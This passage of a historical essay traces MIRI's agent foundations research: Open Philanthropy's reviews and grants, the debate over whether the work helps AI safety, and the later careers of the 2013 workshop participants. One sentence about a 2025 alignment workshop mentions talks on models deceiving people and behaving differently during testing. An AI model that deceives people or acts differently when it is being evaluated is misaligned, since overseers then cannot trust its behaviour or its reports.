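The publication record is somewhat more favorable. The HOL paper appeared at a conference on interactive theorem proving, and the grain of truth paper at Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's leading conferences. According to MIRI, the Benford paper was revised for a 2016 conference on artificial general intelligence. "Logical Induction" took longer to publish. A critic of the later funding complained in *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy concerning projects on AI risks?* that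 no peer-reviewed journal had published it two years after it went online, although a shorter account by the same authors had appeared in a conference's proceedings in 2017. Neither MIRI nor Open Philanthropy offered citation counts, which would have shown whether other researchers were using the results.

### Had the reviewers looked at the wrong thing?

Soares agreed with much of the criticism. He thought that neither "Inductive Coherence" nor the paper on delays was particularly compelling alone. MIRI's interest was in the conflict between the obvious ways of doing the two tasks, which logical induction later resolved. He had predicted only a 20% chance that outside reviewers would rate "Inductive Coherence" "good" and an 8% chance for the paper on delays. He gave the HOL paper a 10% chance, which proved too pessimistic.

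In the comments on MIRI's autumn fundraising appeal, Soares explained why MIRI had submitted the two papers. He said he had originally offered the incompatibility itself as one of four important results from 2015. Open Philanthropy's reviewers then judged each paper separately. Soares had also offered the grain of truth paper, which he thought had at least a 40% chance of impressing outsiders, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other criteria. The choice was limited anyway, since MIRI had put out only ten papers on its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016.

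Soares said the proof in the paper on delays had taken less than a week. He thought the impressive step was identifying the two jobs and noticing the conflict, which Scott Garrabrant had done.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at Oxford who gave money to MIRI that year, made a similar objection. He thought the comparison with a graduate student was "bemusingly unfair" because much of MIRI's work was to state vague problems in technical terms, after which the solutions may be easy. He added that a supervised student was a poor comparison because laying the foundations of a new field is harder than filling in details of an established one. He could believe that MIRI's output matched that of some of the most talented mathematics doctoral students at Oxford, but he thought the wording implied a much lower standard. He was impressed by the new foundation for game theory, which the review had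 left out. He agreed that MIRI's writing had often been unclear.

Steinhardt replied that the reviewers had also considered the theory-building, since they asked whether the definitions made sense and whether the results meant anything. The published reviews support him, especially those of "Inductive Coherence". But Cotton-Barratt was right that the reviewers could not give MIRI much credit for a combination they had not seen. They had no access to the work on logical induction, which was the best evidence that the two modest papers had been worth writing.

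Yudkowsky had made a broader argument before the reviews. He expected a technique that really helped with AI safety to have a simple core that would seem obvious to a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem. He took difficult proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused. He may be right, but his argument makes the research very hard for outsiders to test, because an unimpressed reviewer would not be evidence of failure. Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI had predicted lukewarm reviews whether or not it had made substantial progress.

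Gregory Lewis, a commenter on MIRI's appeal, found this worrying. He too thought the comparison with a student was harsh, because the review covered only a selection of papers. But Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, and Dewey had spent 100 hours on the question. If MIRI could not convince even him, Lewis wrote, it seemed "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". Soares blamed himself for much of this. He had assumed that Dewey shared his concepts, and learned halfway through, from Dewey's notes, that he had failed to convey many of them. Steinhardt had left the April 2013 workshop with a similar misunderstanding.

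### Why MIRI still got the money

Open Philanthropy tentatively concluded that agent foundations had little potential to reduce AI risks compared with other research it might support. It thought one could make a case for any grant from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

Several of Open Philanthropy's reasons for choosing $500,000 had little to do with the papers. MIRI had been early in explaining why it is hard to give an AI the right goals, and had helped other useful people and organisations get started. Its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review. Open Philanthropy also hoped for better results from the new machine learning programme, and valued having some researchers who were unusually pessimistic about standard approaches. Finally, it recognised that it might be wrong, since Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest of the four advisers, tended to be the most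 optimistic about MIRI's work.

Open Philanthropy had planned a deeper reassessment after two years, but changed its mind sooner. In October 2017, it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017). The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, but said the machine learning community generally considered them outstanding. It had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was interested in AI safety and as excited about MIRI's mathematics. It had also made several other grants in the field by then, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

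Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it had become more confident that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. That is a reasonable basis for funding risky research, but a single unpublished review is weak evidence for other people to rely on. A critic of Open Philanthropy's funding policy complained that it had explained a grant more than seven times as large as its previous one in far fewer words.

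Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. In *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), MIRI said it would need enough other donors to keep that share from rising. Lewis had bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable. He lost, and the winner had him pay the money to MIRI.

### Would it help to make AI safe?

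The advisers' doubts about relevance mostly concerned what kind of AI people would build. They strongly agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. One reviewer in Open Philanthropy's collection admired the HOL paper but expected AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only when useful, and so never to meet the Löbian obstacle. Another questioned whether "Inductive Coherence" had much to do with safety, arguing that a system that misses a pattern can be safe if it estimates its uncertainty well, while one that meets the paper's requirements can be certain of something it has not proved, as long as more computing time would correct it.

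Soares replied that MIRI did not expect advanced AI to be a theorem prover, and that it used logic because logic was the best available tool for describing what programs do. He argued that if a rule of thumb approximates a method that fails, the rule of thumb will probably fail too.

In July 2017, Dewey set out his own view at length in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey 2017). The quoted phrase is MIRI's name for its research on logical uncertainty, decision theory and self-trust. As Dewey described the case for this research, people will be unable to intervene in many plausible AI systems once those systems are capable enough. On this argument, designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic, so they ought to understand what they are doing first.

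He accepted much of this, but thought that if the research matured and little other safety research happened, it would have only about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build safe AI. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other safety research.

One reason was that he could find no case in which a complete formal description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. The best-known such description, AIXI, is of an agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. Two accomplished researchers had told him that AIXI inspired them, but MIRI was promising more than inspiration.

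Dewey was also struck by how few AI researchers advocated the work, even though some had taken up MIRI's other problems, such as how to give an AI the right goals. Few professional philosophers championed MIRI's decision theory either, though Dewey believed it was a significant advance in philosophy. He attributed this to social barriers and poor communication. He did not discount the AI researchers' lack of interest in the same way, because the philosophers who had seriously evaluated the decision theory thought well of it, and he knew of no similar support for the rest of the work. The enthusiastic review of logical induction, which Open Philanthropy cited that autumn, was some evidence of the kind he had found missing.

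The last step, from 20% to 10%, depended on an alternative that drew heavily on Christiano's writing. People would train an AI to reason in steps that humans demonstrate or approve of, and to check with them when unsure. A harmful decision would then have to come from a chain of steps that humans had endorsed. The AI would not need to understand human wishes perfectly, since even a vague understanding is enough to recognize that people do not want to be killed.

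Soares answered with an example from programming. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. This seemingly small decision was still a major source of security holes decades later. He feared that early choices in AI design would cause similarly lasting problems, and hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would guide designers as probability theory already does. He thought AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas that researchers were already using.

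Another commenter compared the research to temporal logic, which programmers use to state requirements such as "a process that requests access will eventually get it". Temporal logic describes only part of a system, but it helps programmers avoid writing programs whose parts wait for each other forever. It seems a better model of success than AIXI, because a theory could be useful without describing a whole AI.

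The longest exchange was about whether Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano conceded that people had discussed it less, but said it was concrete enough to write as code, which made it easier to criticise. He added that MIRI would face many of the same problems, since a logical inductor can be unreliable in much the same ways as a machine learning system. The commenter who had raised the objection pointed out that all four of Open Philanthropy's advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it. Asked who else knew MIRI's work well enough, the commenter named Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Stuart Armstrong, among others. All three had taken part in MIRI's workshops, so they knew the subject but were not independent of MIRI.

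Nobody had a test that could settle the matter. Dewey suggested testing the theory by using it to work out how an existing system, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, might fail. AlphaGo already faces a kind of logical uncertainty, because it has to guess the results of calculations too long to finish. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Rice and Manheim (2022) still called the approach one of the most controversial in the field and sorted through competing accounts of how it was supposed to help. Soares himself had said in MIRI's question session of October 2016 that logical induction was "not terribly useful in isolation" for making AI systems safe.

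### Was it worth the cost?

Dewey was willing to support some of MIRI's work even with a 10% chance of success, because few other funders or researchers were likely to take it up. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to show whether the research deserved more support. But he expected most of the value of safety grants at that time to come from bringing capable people into the field, and he thought agent foundations was worse at this than other research because so few AI researchers liked it.

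Lewis was harsher, and doubted that the results justified an organisation spending about $2 million a year. MIRI put its budget at $950,000 in 2014, $1.65 million in 2015 and about $1.75 million in 2016. Most of this spending came after the workshops of 2012 and 2013 had produced their best-known results.

MIRI did not publish the cost of the workshops. It forecast in 2013 that each would cost about $5,000, which comes to $115,000 for all 23, but many were larger than planned and the forecast almost certainly excluded salaries. Even at five times the forecast, the workshops would have cost $575,000 over four years, while MIRI's total budget for the last three of those years alone was $4.35 million. The complaints about value for money are therefore mainly about MIRI's permanent staff.

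The workshops also took at most 1,175 days of participants' time, or about five years' work for one person. This figure is the length of each meeting multiplied by the number of people, and it is a maximum because some left early. Open Philanthropy's comparison with a graduate student cannot show whether that time was well spent, because the reviewers did not examine the results that came most directly from the workshops.

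## What became of the participants and the research programme

One way to judge the workshops is by what the participants did afterwards. Some are now prominent in AI safety and others in pure mathematics, so selected examples could make the workshops look more successful than they were. A fairer sample is everyone who attended the workshops of September, November and December 2013, apart from Yudkowsky, the only member of MIRI's staff there. These were the last workshops before MIRI began to favour people who had attended before, and its participant lists give 27 names.

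Thirteen of the 27 already knew MIRI. Seven had come to an earlier workshop in the series. Wei Dai and Gary Drescher had attended the decision theory meeting of 2010, and Vladimir Slepnev and Nisan Stiennon had worked on the same problems online. John Baez had interviewed Yudkowsky, and Nate Soares had posted his guide to the tiling paper. The other 14 have no recorded earlier contact with MIRI, though some had probably read its work.

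In the table, "later workshops" lists the years from 2014 to 2017 in which MIRI named the person as a participant. "Paper or report" means they wrote or co-wrote one on the workshops' problems, not counting blog posts. "AI safety work" means a later position at MIRI or elsewhere. The last two columns may be incomplete.

| Participant | Knew MIRI | Later workshops | Paper or report | AI safety work |
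|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Armstrong | yes | – | – | yes |
| John Baez | yes | – | – | – |
| Mihály Bárász | yes | 2014 | yes | – |
| Paul Christiano | yes | 2014, 2016, 2017 | yes | yes |
| Wei Dai | yes | 2017 | – | – |
| Daniel Dewey | yes | – | – | yes |
| Gary Drescher | yes | – | – | – |
| Benja Fallenstein | yes | 2014–2016 | yes | yes |
| Patrick LaVictoire | yes | 2014–2017 | yes | yes |
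| Will Sawin | yes | – | yes | – |
| Vladimir Slepnev | yes | – | – | – |
| Nate Soares | yes | 2014–2016 | yes | yes |
| Nisan Stiennon | yes | 2014, 2016 | yes | yes |
| Nate Ackerman | no | – | – | – |
| Catrin Campbell-Moore | no | – | yes | – |
| Kenny Easwaran | no | – | yes | – |
| Cameron Freer | no | 2016 | – | – |
| Jeremy Hahn | no | – | yes | – |
| Jacob Hilton | no | 2015 | – | yes |
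| Ramana Kumar | no | 2016 | yes | yes |
| Jan Leike | no | 2015 | yes | yes |
| Wojtek Moczydlowski | no | – | – | – |
| Michele Reilly | no | 2015 | – | – |
| Ilya Shpitser | no | – | – | – |
| Bas Steunebrink | no | – | – | – |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | no | 2017 | – | yes |
| Gregory Wheeler | no | – | – | – |

Thirteen of the 27 participants came back to a later workshop, at least 12 wrote a paper or report, and at least 11 went on to work on AI safety. Eight did none of these things. Among the 14 newcomers, six came back, five wrote something and four went into AI safety. The rates were somewhat higher among the 13 who already knew MIRI, with seven in each category, but three of the seven who came back had joined MIRI's staff.

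This record for newcomers is better than Muehlhauser's disappointment in early 2014 suggests, and it supports the simpler explanation that he had looked too soon. But only four of the 14 published on these problems in an academic journal or at a conference, and two of them, Kumar and Leike, published with Fallenstein.

### Back to their own subjects

Will Sawin and Jeremy Hahn are the sort of mathematicians MIRI had hoped to reach. Sawin was still a student when he proved the July 2013 theorem about Π₁ and Π₂ statements, which he and Demski wrote up as a MIRI report, and the December theorem about circular definitions. He finished his doctorate at Princeton in 2016 under the number theorist Nicholas Katz, according to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Will Sawin*, and then worked at ETH Zürich. He is now a professor at Princeton. He describes his research as mostly number theory and combinatorics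 and doesn't mention logic or AI.

Hahn, who wrote the report on the 90% puzzle, was at an even earlier stage. He received his doctorate from Harvard in 2018, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Jeremy Hahn*. He is now an associate professor at MIT and studies algebraic topology. In 2023 he and three colleagues found counterexamples to the telescope conjecture, a central problem in that field. Their work won a Clay Research Award in April 2026, according to *A solution to the telescope conjecture, June 2023* by Ravenel, who had proposed the conjecture.

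MIRI evidently selected well, at least in these two cases. Neither man changed subject, but they didn't need to in order to be useful. MIRI would have judged Sawin's visits a failure if it had counted only future recruits, yet his July theorem, which he found at a week-long meeting, showed which demand "Logical Induction" would have to give up.

Sawin has since co-written a 19-page paper of remarks on an OpenAI model's disproof, in May 2026, of the unit distance conjecture (The Decoder, May 2026). The conjecture, posed by Paul Erdős, concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The paper's nine authors include Timothy Gowers and Victor Wang, who lists it among his publications.

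John Baez was already an established mathematical physicist in 2013. He had publicly discussed the first workshop's draft before he attended, and MIRI recommended two posts he wrote about the December meeting. That week he also wrote about Löb's theorem on Google+, where Gowers asked for even a hint of what it might have to do with AI. Qiaochu Yuan, a past participant, answered him. Gowers's question suggests that a mathematician could follow the news about these results for months without learning why MIRI wanted them.

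Baez has stayed interested in logic. In a long series of blog conversations with Michael Weiss, he works through a version of logic based on category theory, including a generalisation of Gödel's completeness theorem. He may owe some of that interest to the workshop, but he was thinking about logic before it, and logic is a natural subject for someone who has spent years on category theory.

### Two philosophers

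Catrin Campbell-Moore left the most detailed record of any newcomer, and it shows how hard it is to tell what a workshop changed. Her 2015 article on self-referential probability briefly discusses the November 2012 theory. In the acknowledgements, she thanks the audience at MIRI's Oxford workshop, so she evidently presented her work there. But she also thanks six other audiences, and her bibliography shows she had consulted MIRI's draft by 10 June 2013, five months before the workshop.

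In her doctoral thesis, *Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) says that her supervisor, Hannes Leitgeb, gave her the original idea and motivation. She doesn't name MIRI in the preface, though she lists Oxford among 13 places where she gave talks. She also thanks Gregory Wheeler, who came to the Oxford and December workshops. All three worked at the same centre for mathematical philosophy in Munich, where Leitgeb had published on the subject in 2012, so MIRI had found a group already interested in its problem.

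The thesis goes well beyond the article. Campbell-Moore asks, for example, what Alice should believe when her boss will promote her only if she lacks confidence. Alice can't pretend to lack it, so she will get the promotion if and only if her degree of belief that she'll get it is below 1/2. The philosopher Michael Caie had proposed judging Alice's beliefs by how accurate they would be if she held them.

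If we measure inaccuracy by squared error, the lowest error Alice can get for her belief that she will be promoted is 1/4, which she reaches by being exactly 50% sure. In that case she won't be promoted, so the most accurate belief about *not* being promoted is 100%, with an error of 0. The laws of probability would require 50% for that belief too, which would add another 1/4 of error. By Caie's standard, then, Alice's two degrees of belief should add up to 150%. Campbell-Moore shows that similar cases would require negative degrees of belief, or different degrees of belief in logically equivalent sentences. She suggests rejecting the standard and having Alice estimate the accuracy of possible beliefs from the point of view of her current beliefs. She also thinks people shouldn't bet according to their degrees of belief in this case.

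Catrin Campbell-Moore is now a senior lecturer in philosophy at Bristol. Her university page, *Dr Catrin Campbell-Moore*, lists a research project, "Undermining Beliefs and Imprecise Probabilities". The title fits Alice's case, because holding the belief that she will be promoted undermines it. Campbell-Moore has worked on questions close to MIRI's for more than a decade, but she would very probably have done so without the workshop.

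There is stronger evidence that a workshop influenced Kenny Easwaran. He thought of his classification of Newcomb-like problems at the September meeting and published it in a philosophy journal in 2019. A survey of the participants as late as 2018 would have missed it.

### The people MIRI hired

The workshops had their clearest effect on MIRI's own staff. MIRI used them to look for researchers and hired Fallenstein, Soares and LaVictoire from this group of 27. All three already knew MIRI, so it was choosing among people who had approached it.

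Jessica Taylor attended in April 2013 and so falls outside the group, but a later comment of hers is the best evidence that a workshop helped to produce the reflective oracles of 2015, which she published with Fallenstein and Paul Christiano. Replying to a post about programs that consult an oracle on each other's output probabilities, she writes that she can't remember exactly which formulation she "discussed with Paul at the workshop". This sounds like reflective oracles. She doesn't name the workshop, but April 2013 is the only one before the 2015 paper at which MIRI lists both her and Christiano.

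Few of the researchers stayed at MIRI permanently. Taylor led the machine learning programme that MIRI announced in 2016, and by November 2017 MIRI listed her as independent. LaVictoire was still on the staff in April 2017. Soares stayed, became director and took on a more public role.

### Careers in AI safety

Jan Leike has become the best known of the newcomers. He attended the Oxford workshop in 2013 while at Freiburg, and an introductory workshop in 2015 while at the Australian National University. He later led alignment research at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic in 2024. Jacob Hilton, who also attended the Oxford workshop and one in 2015, worked at OpenAI before joining the Alignment Research Center, a theory group that Christiano founded in 2021. Ramana Kumar worked on safety at DeepMind, and Andreas Stuhlmüller founded Ought, a nonprofit that tested some of Christiano's ideas.

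The workshops may not have shaped these careers, which would look much the same if the workshops had only been good at picking people. MIRI invited applicants who were able and already curious about its problems, and such people were more likely than others to end up in AI safety anyway. The field also grew enormously over the next decade, and the big AI companies set up safety teams and paid well, so someone like Leike had several ways to enter the field.

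Comparing attendees with the 37 promising applicants who missed the 2013 workshops would show the workshops' effect much better than counting successes among attendees alone. If a far smaller share of the 37 had gone into AI safety, the workshops would look more important. The comparison would not be conclusive, because MIRI may have invited the strongest applicants first, and some of the 37 probably attended later workshops.

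At least four of the 27 worked at OpenAI: Christiano, Leike, Hilton and Stiennon, who was the lead author of a 2020 paper on training language models to write summaries that people prefer. Of the other three, MIRI lists only Stiennon as attending a workshop with Christiano, and he had known Christiano since at least 2012. The records therefore give little support to the idea that people met Christiano at a workshop and followed him to OpenAI.

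### MIRI changes direction again

MIRI held three more workshops in 2017 and one in July 2018. The first, in March, was for people with technical backgrounds who hadn't worked much with MIRI before. In April, 17 people came to a weekend on machine learning. They included Dan Hendrycks, who later founded the Center for AI Safety, and Ethan Perez, who later did safety research at Anthropic. Ten people met in November to compare MIRI's research with Christiano's. Four of them, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen, were MIRI researchers who had attended a workshop before joining the staff. Research interns from MIRI and from Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley met at the 2018 workshop.

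MIRI later lost confidence that technical research would succeed in time. In January 2024 it announced that policy and public communication would come first, and its agent foundations team left that year. The new priorities largely reversed MIRI's 2013 decision to cut back on outreach and concentrate on research.

Soares's career followed the same course. In September 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public. According to a summary in the Alignment Research Feed, MIRI's March 2026 newsletter promoted a film, *The AI Doc*, to policymakers and the public, and reported on MIRI's policy work. Rob Bensinger, who co-wrote the newsletter with one other person, had turned Yudkowsky's notes on an open problem into articles for researchers in 2013. The page on which MIRI had announced the first workshop's result also carried a banner for the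 film.

### Where the research is done now

Several people who worked on agent foundations at MIRI are working together again at Resolution, a nonprofit. Researchers from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, an alignment theory research group, founded it in June 2026 under the name Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). In its launch statement, Resolution argues that experiments at AI companies are unlikely to provide strong grounds for confidence before a superintelligent system is trained. It plans to back several lines of theory and experiment, any of which could fail, and to automate as much of the work as it can.

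The five members of Resolution's agent foundations team are Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant attended MIRI's workshops between 2013 and 2015. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the team is studying what concepts are, how one agent can trust another, and better foundations for game theory. The research on trust continues the work on tiling that began with the Löbian obstacle.

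In a footnote, Gillen names the results he wants the team to build on. They include logical induction, reflective oracles and tiling agents, but not the reflection principle of November 2012 or the cooperating programs of April 2013. The omission is striking because those two results came most directly out of a workshop, though not much can be inferred from a footnote.

Gillen also differs from Muehlhauser on why people should do this research. Muehlhauser had concluded that mathematicians made more useful progress when they kept AI in mind. Gillen thinks the danger from AI is a good reason to do the work, but that without curiosity researchers can easily drift away from the deepest confusions. The two views are compatible, since Muehlhauser was worried about people whose only interest was mathematical, while Gillen doesn't want researchers to lose that interest.

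Gillen thinks this research, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he generally gives higher priority to delaying or stopping the race to build it. The team joined Resolution partly to find out whether AI can speed up its research, and he isn't sure how much it will help. He was worried that work on automating research might make AI more capable in general, though he expects Resolution to avoid that.

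Money is less of a constraint than it used to be. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is giving Resolution $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on its hiring and its need for computing power, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The same funder gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. The comparison is rough because agent foundations is only one part of Resolution, and the grant also pays for computing and some research elsewhere.

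Others work on related theory outside Resolution. Vanessa Kosoy, who attended an introductory workshop in 2015, has her own research agenda. People who want to recruit mathematicians also point them to the Alignment Research Center and to ARIA, a British government research agency that funds mathematical work on AI safety.

### Meetings in 2025 and 2026

AI safety meetings have become much larger. More than 300 researchers attended the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), held just before a major machine learning conference, while MIRI's five workshops in 2013 had 35 participants in total. A meeting the size of the San Diego workshop is closer to a conference than to a week of joint work on one theorem. Its talks dealt with existing systems, for example how models deceive people or behave differently during testing.

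Student groups run workshops that are more like MIRI's introductory weekends. In *Are we cooked?*, an attendee, edwardf8, describes a 2026 workshop, organised by groups at MIT and Harvard, that brings together students who have shown an interest in AI safety through reading groups at their own universities. MIRI recruited in much the same way in 2015, when it invited members of its local MIRIx groups to Berkeley. However, the student workshop is meant to bring people into AI safety in general, not to interest mathematicians in a particular set of problems.

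### Recruiting mathematicians when AI can prove theorems

In 2013 MIRI had to persuade mathematicians that AI deserved their attention, but they no longer need persuading. Kakaes reported in *Transformation*, for example, that 10,000 AI agents directed by mathematicians at OpenAI settled one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2026 by finding a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

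*Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 discussion on Less Wrong, covers AI's effect on the profession. The academic mathematician who started it says that colleagues fear for their jobs and that senior researchers are leaving for AI companies, some without having spent five minutes thinking about the dangers. A year earlier, colleagues responded to his warnings with disbelief, but now they also ask what they should do. He estimates that he has persuaded about 20 people he knows that the chance of catastrophe is above 5%, but he thinks this worked mainly because they already trusted him.

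The most prominent career change is that of Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal and then left academic mathematics to work on safety at OpenAI. He is also one of Sawin's co-authors on the unit distance paper. In 2013 MIRI was hoping that mathematicians of his standing would turn to AI safety, but he isn't on any of its published participant lists.

One person in the discussion asked whether MIRI's old strategy of turning parts of the problem into neat mathematical puzzles had ever won over anyone who would have dismissed the general argument, or at least produced something obviously useful. None of the 27 people traced here is documented as having been won over this way. Leike and Hilton may have been, but their careers don't show what persuaded them. Sawin's theorem is probably the best example of useful work.

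Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote "Logical Induction", no longer thinks the approach can work. He writes in the same discussion that it isn't feasible to point people at the parts of the problem that matter, because hardly anyone is willing to live with a large, unresolved question for years. He would rather see mathematicians work on increasing human intelligence. Another commenter thought that many of the problems were either too hard or badly defined. Proofs about programs have been part of this research since the work on tiling, but programs are so varied that it is difficult to prove much about them in general. Logical counterfactuals are badly defined, since someone first has to decide what properties they should have. A working mathematician agreed with this assessment.

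If they are right, AI's new ability to prove theorems removes only the smaller of two obstacles. A system that can settle a precise conjecture overnight reduces the need for people like Sawin to prove things at a workshop, but someone still has to formulate the conjecture. Yudkowsky estimated in 2013 that stating the Löbian obstacle was about half the work. On that view, mathematicians would now be most valuable for choosing definitions and noticing when a formal question no longer captures the original one. Resolution is betting that the two kinds of work complement each other, and that good theory will make it easier to judge which automated results are worth pursuing.

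The mathematician Lionel Levine is already trying to use AI to state problems too. He announced in the discussion that he had opened a public collection called Math for AI Safety, which began as a survey paper inviting mathematicians into the field. While he was writing the paper, Claude and GPT produced more than 100 pages of open problems, which he has arranged into eight research agendas. In 2013, MIRI's researchers took about two months to write the paper that set out one.
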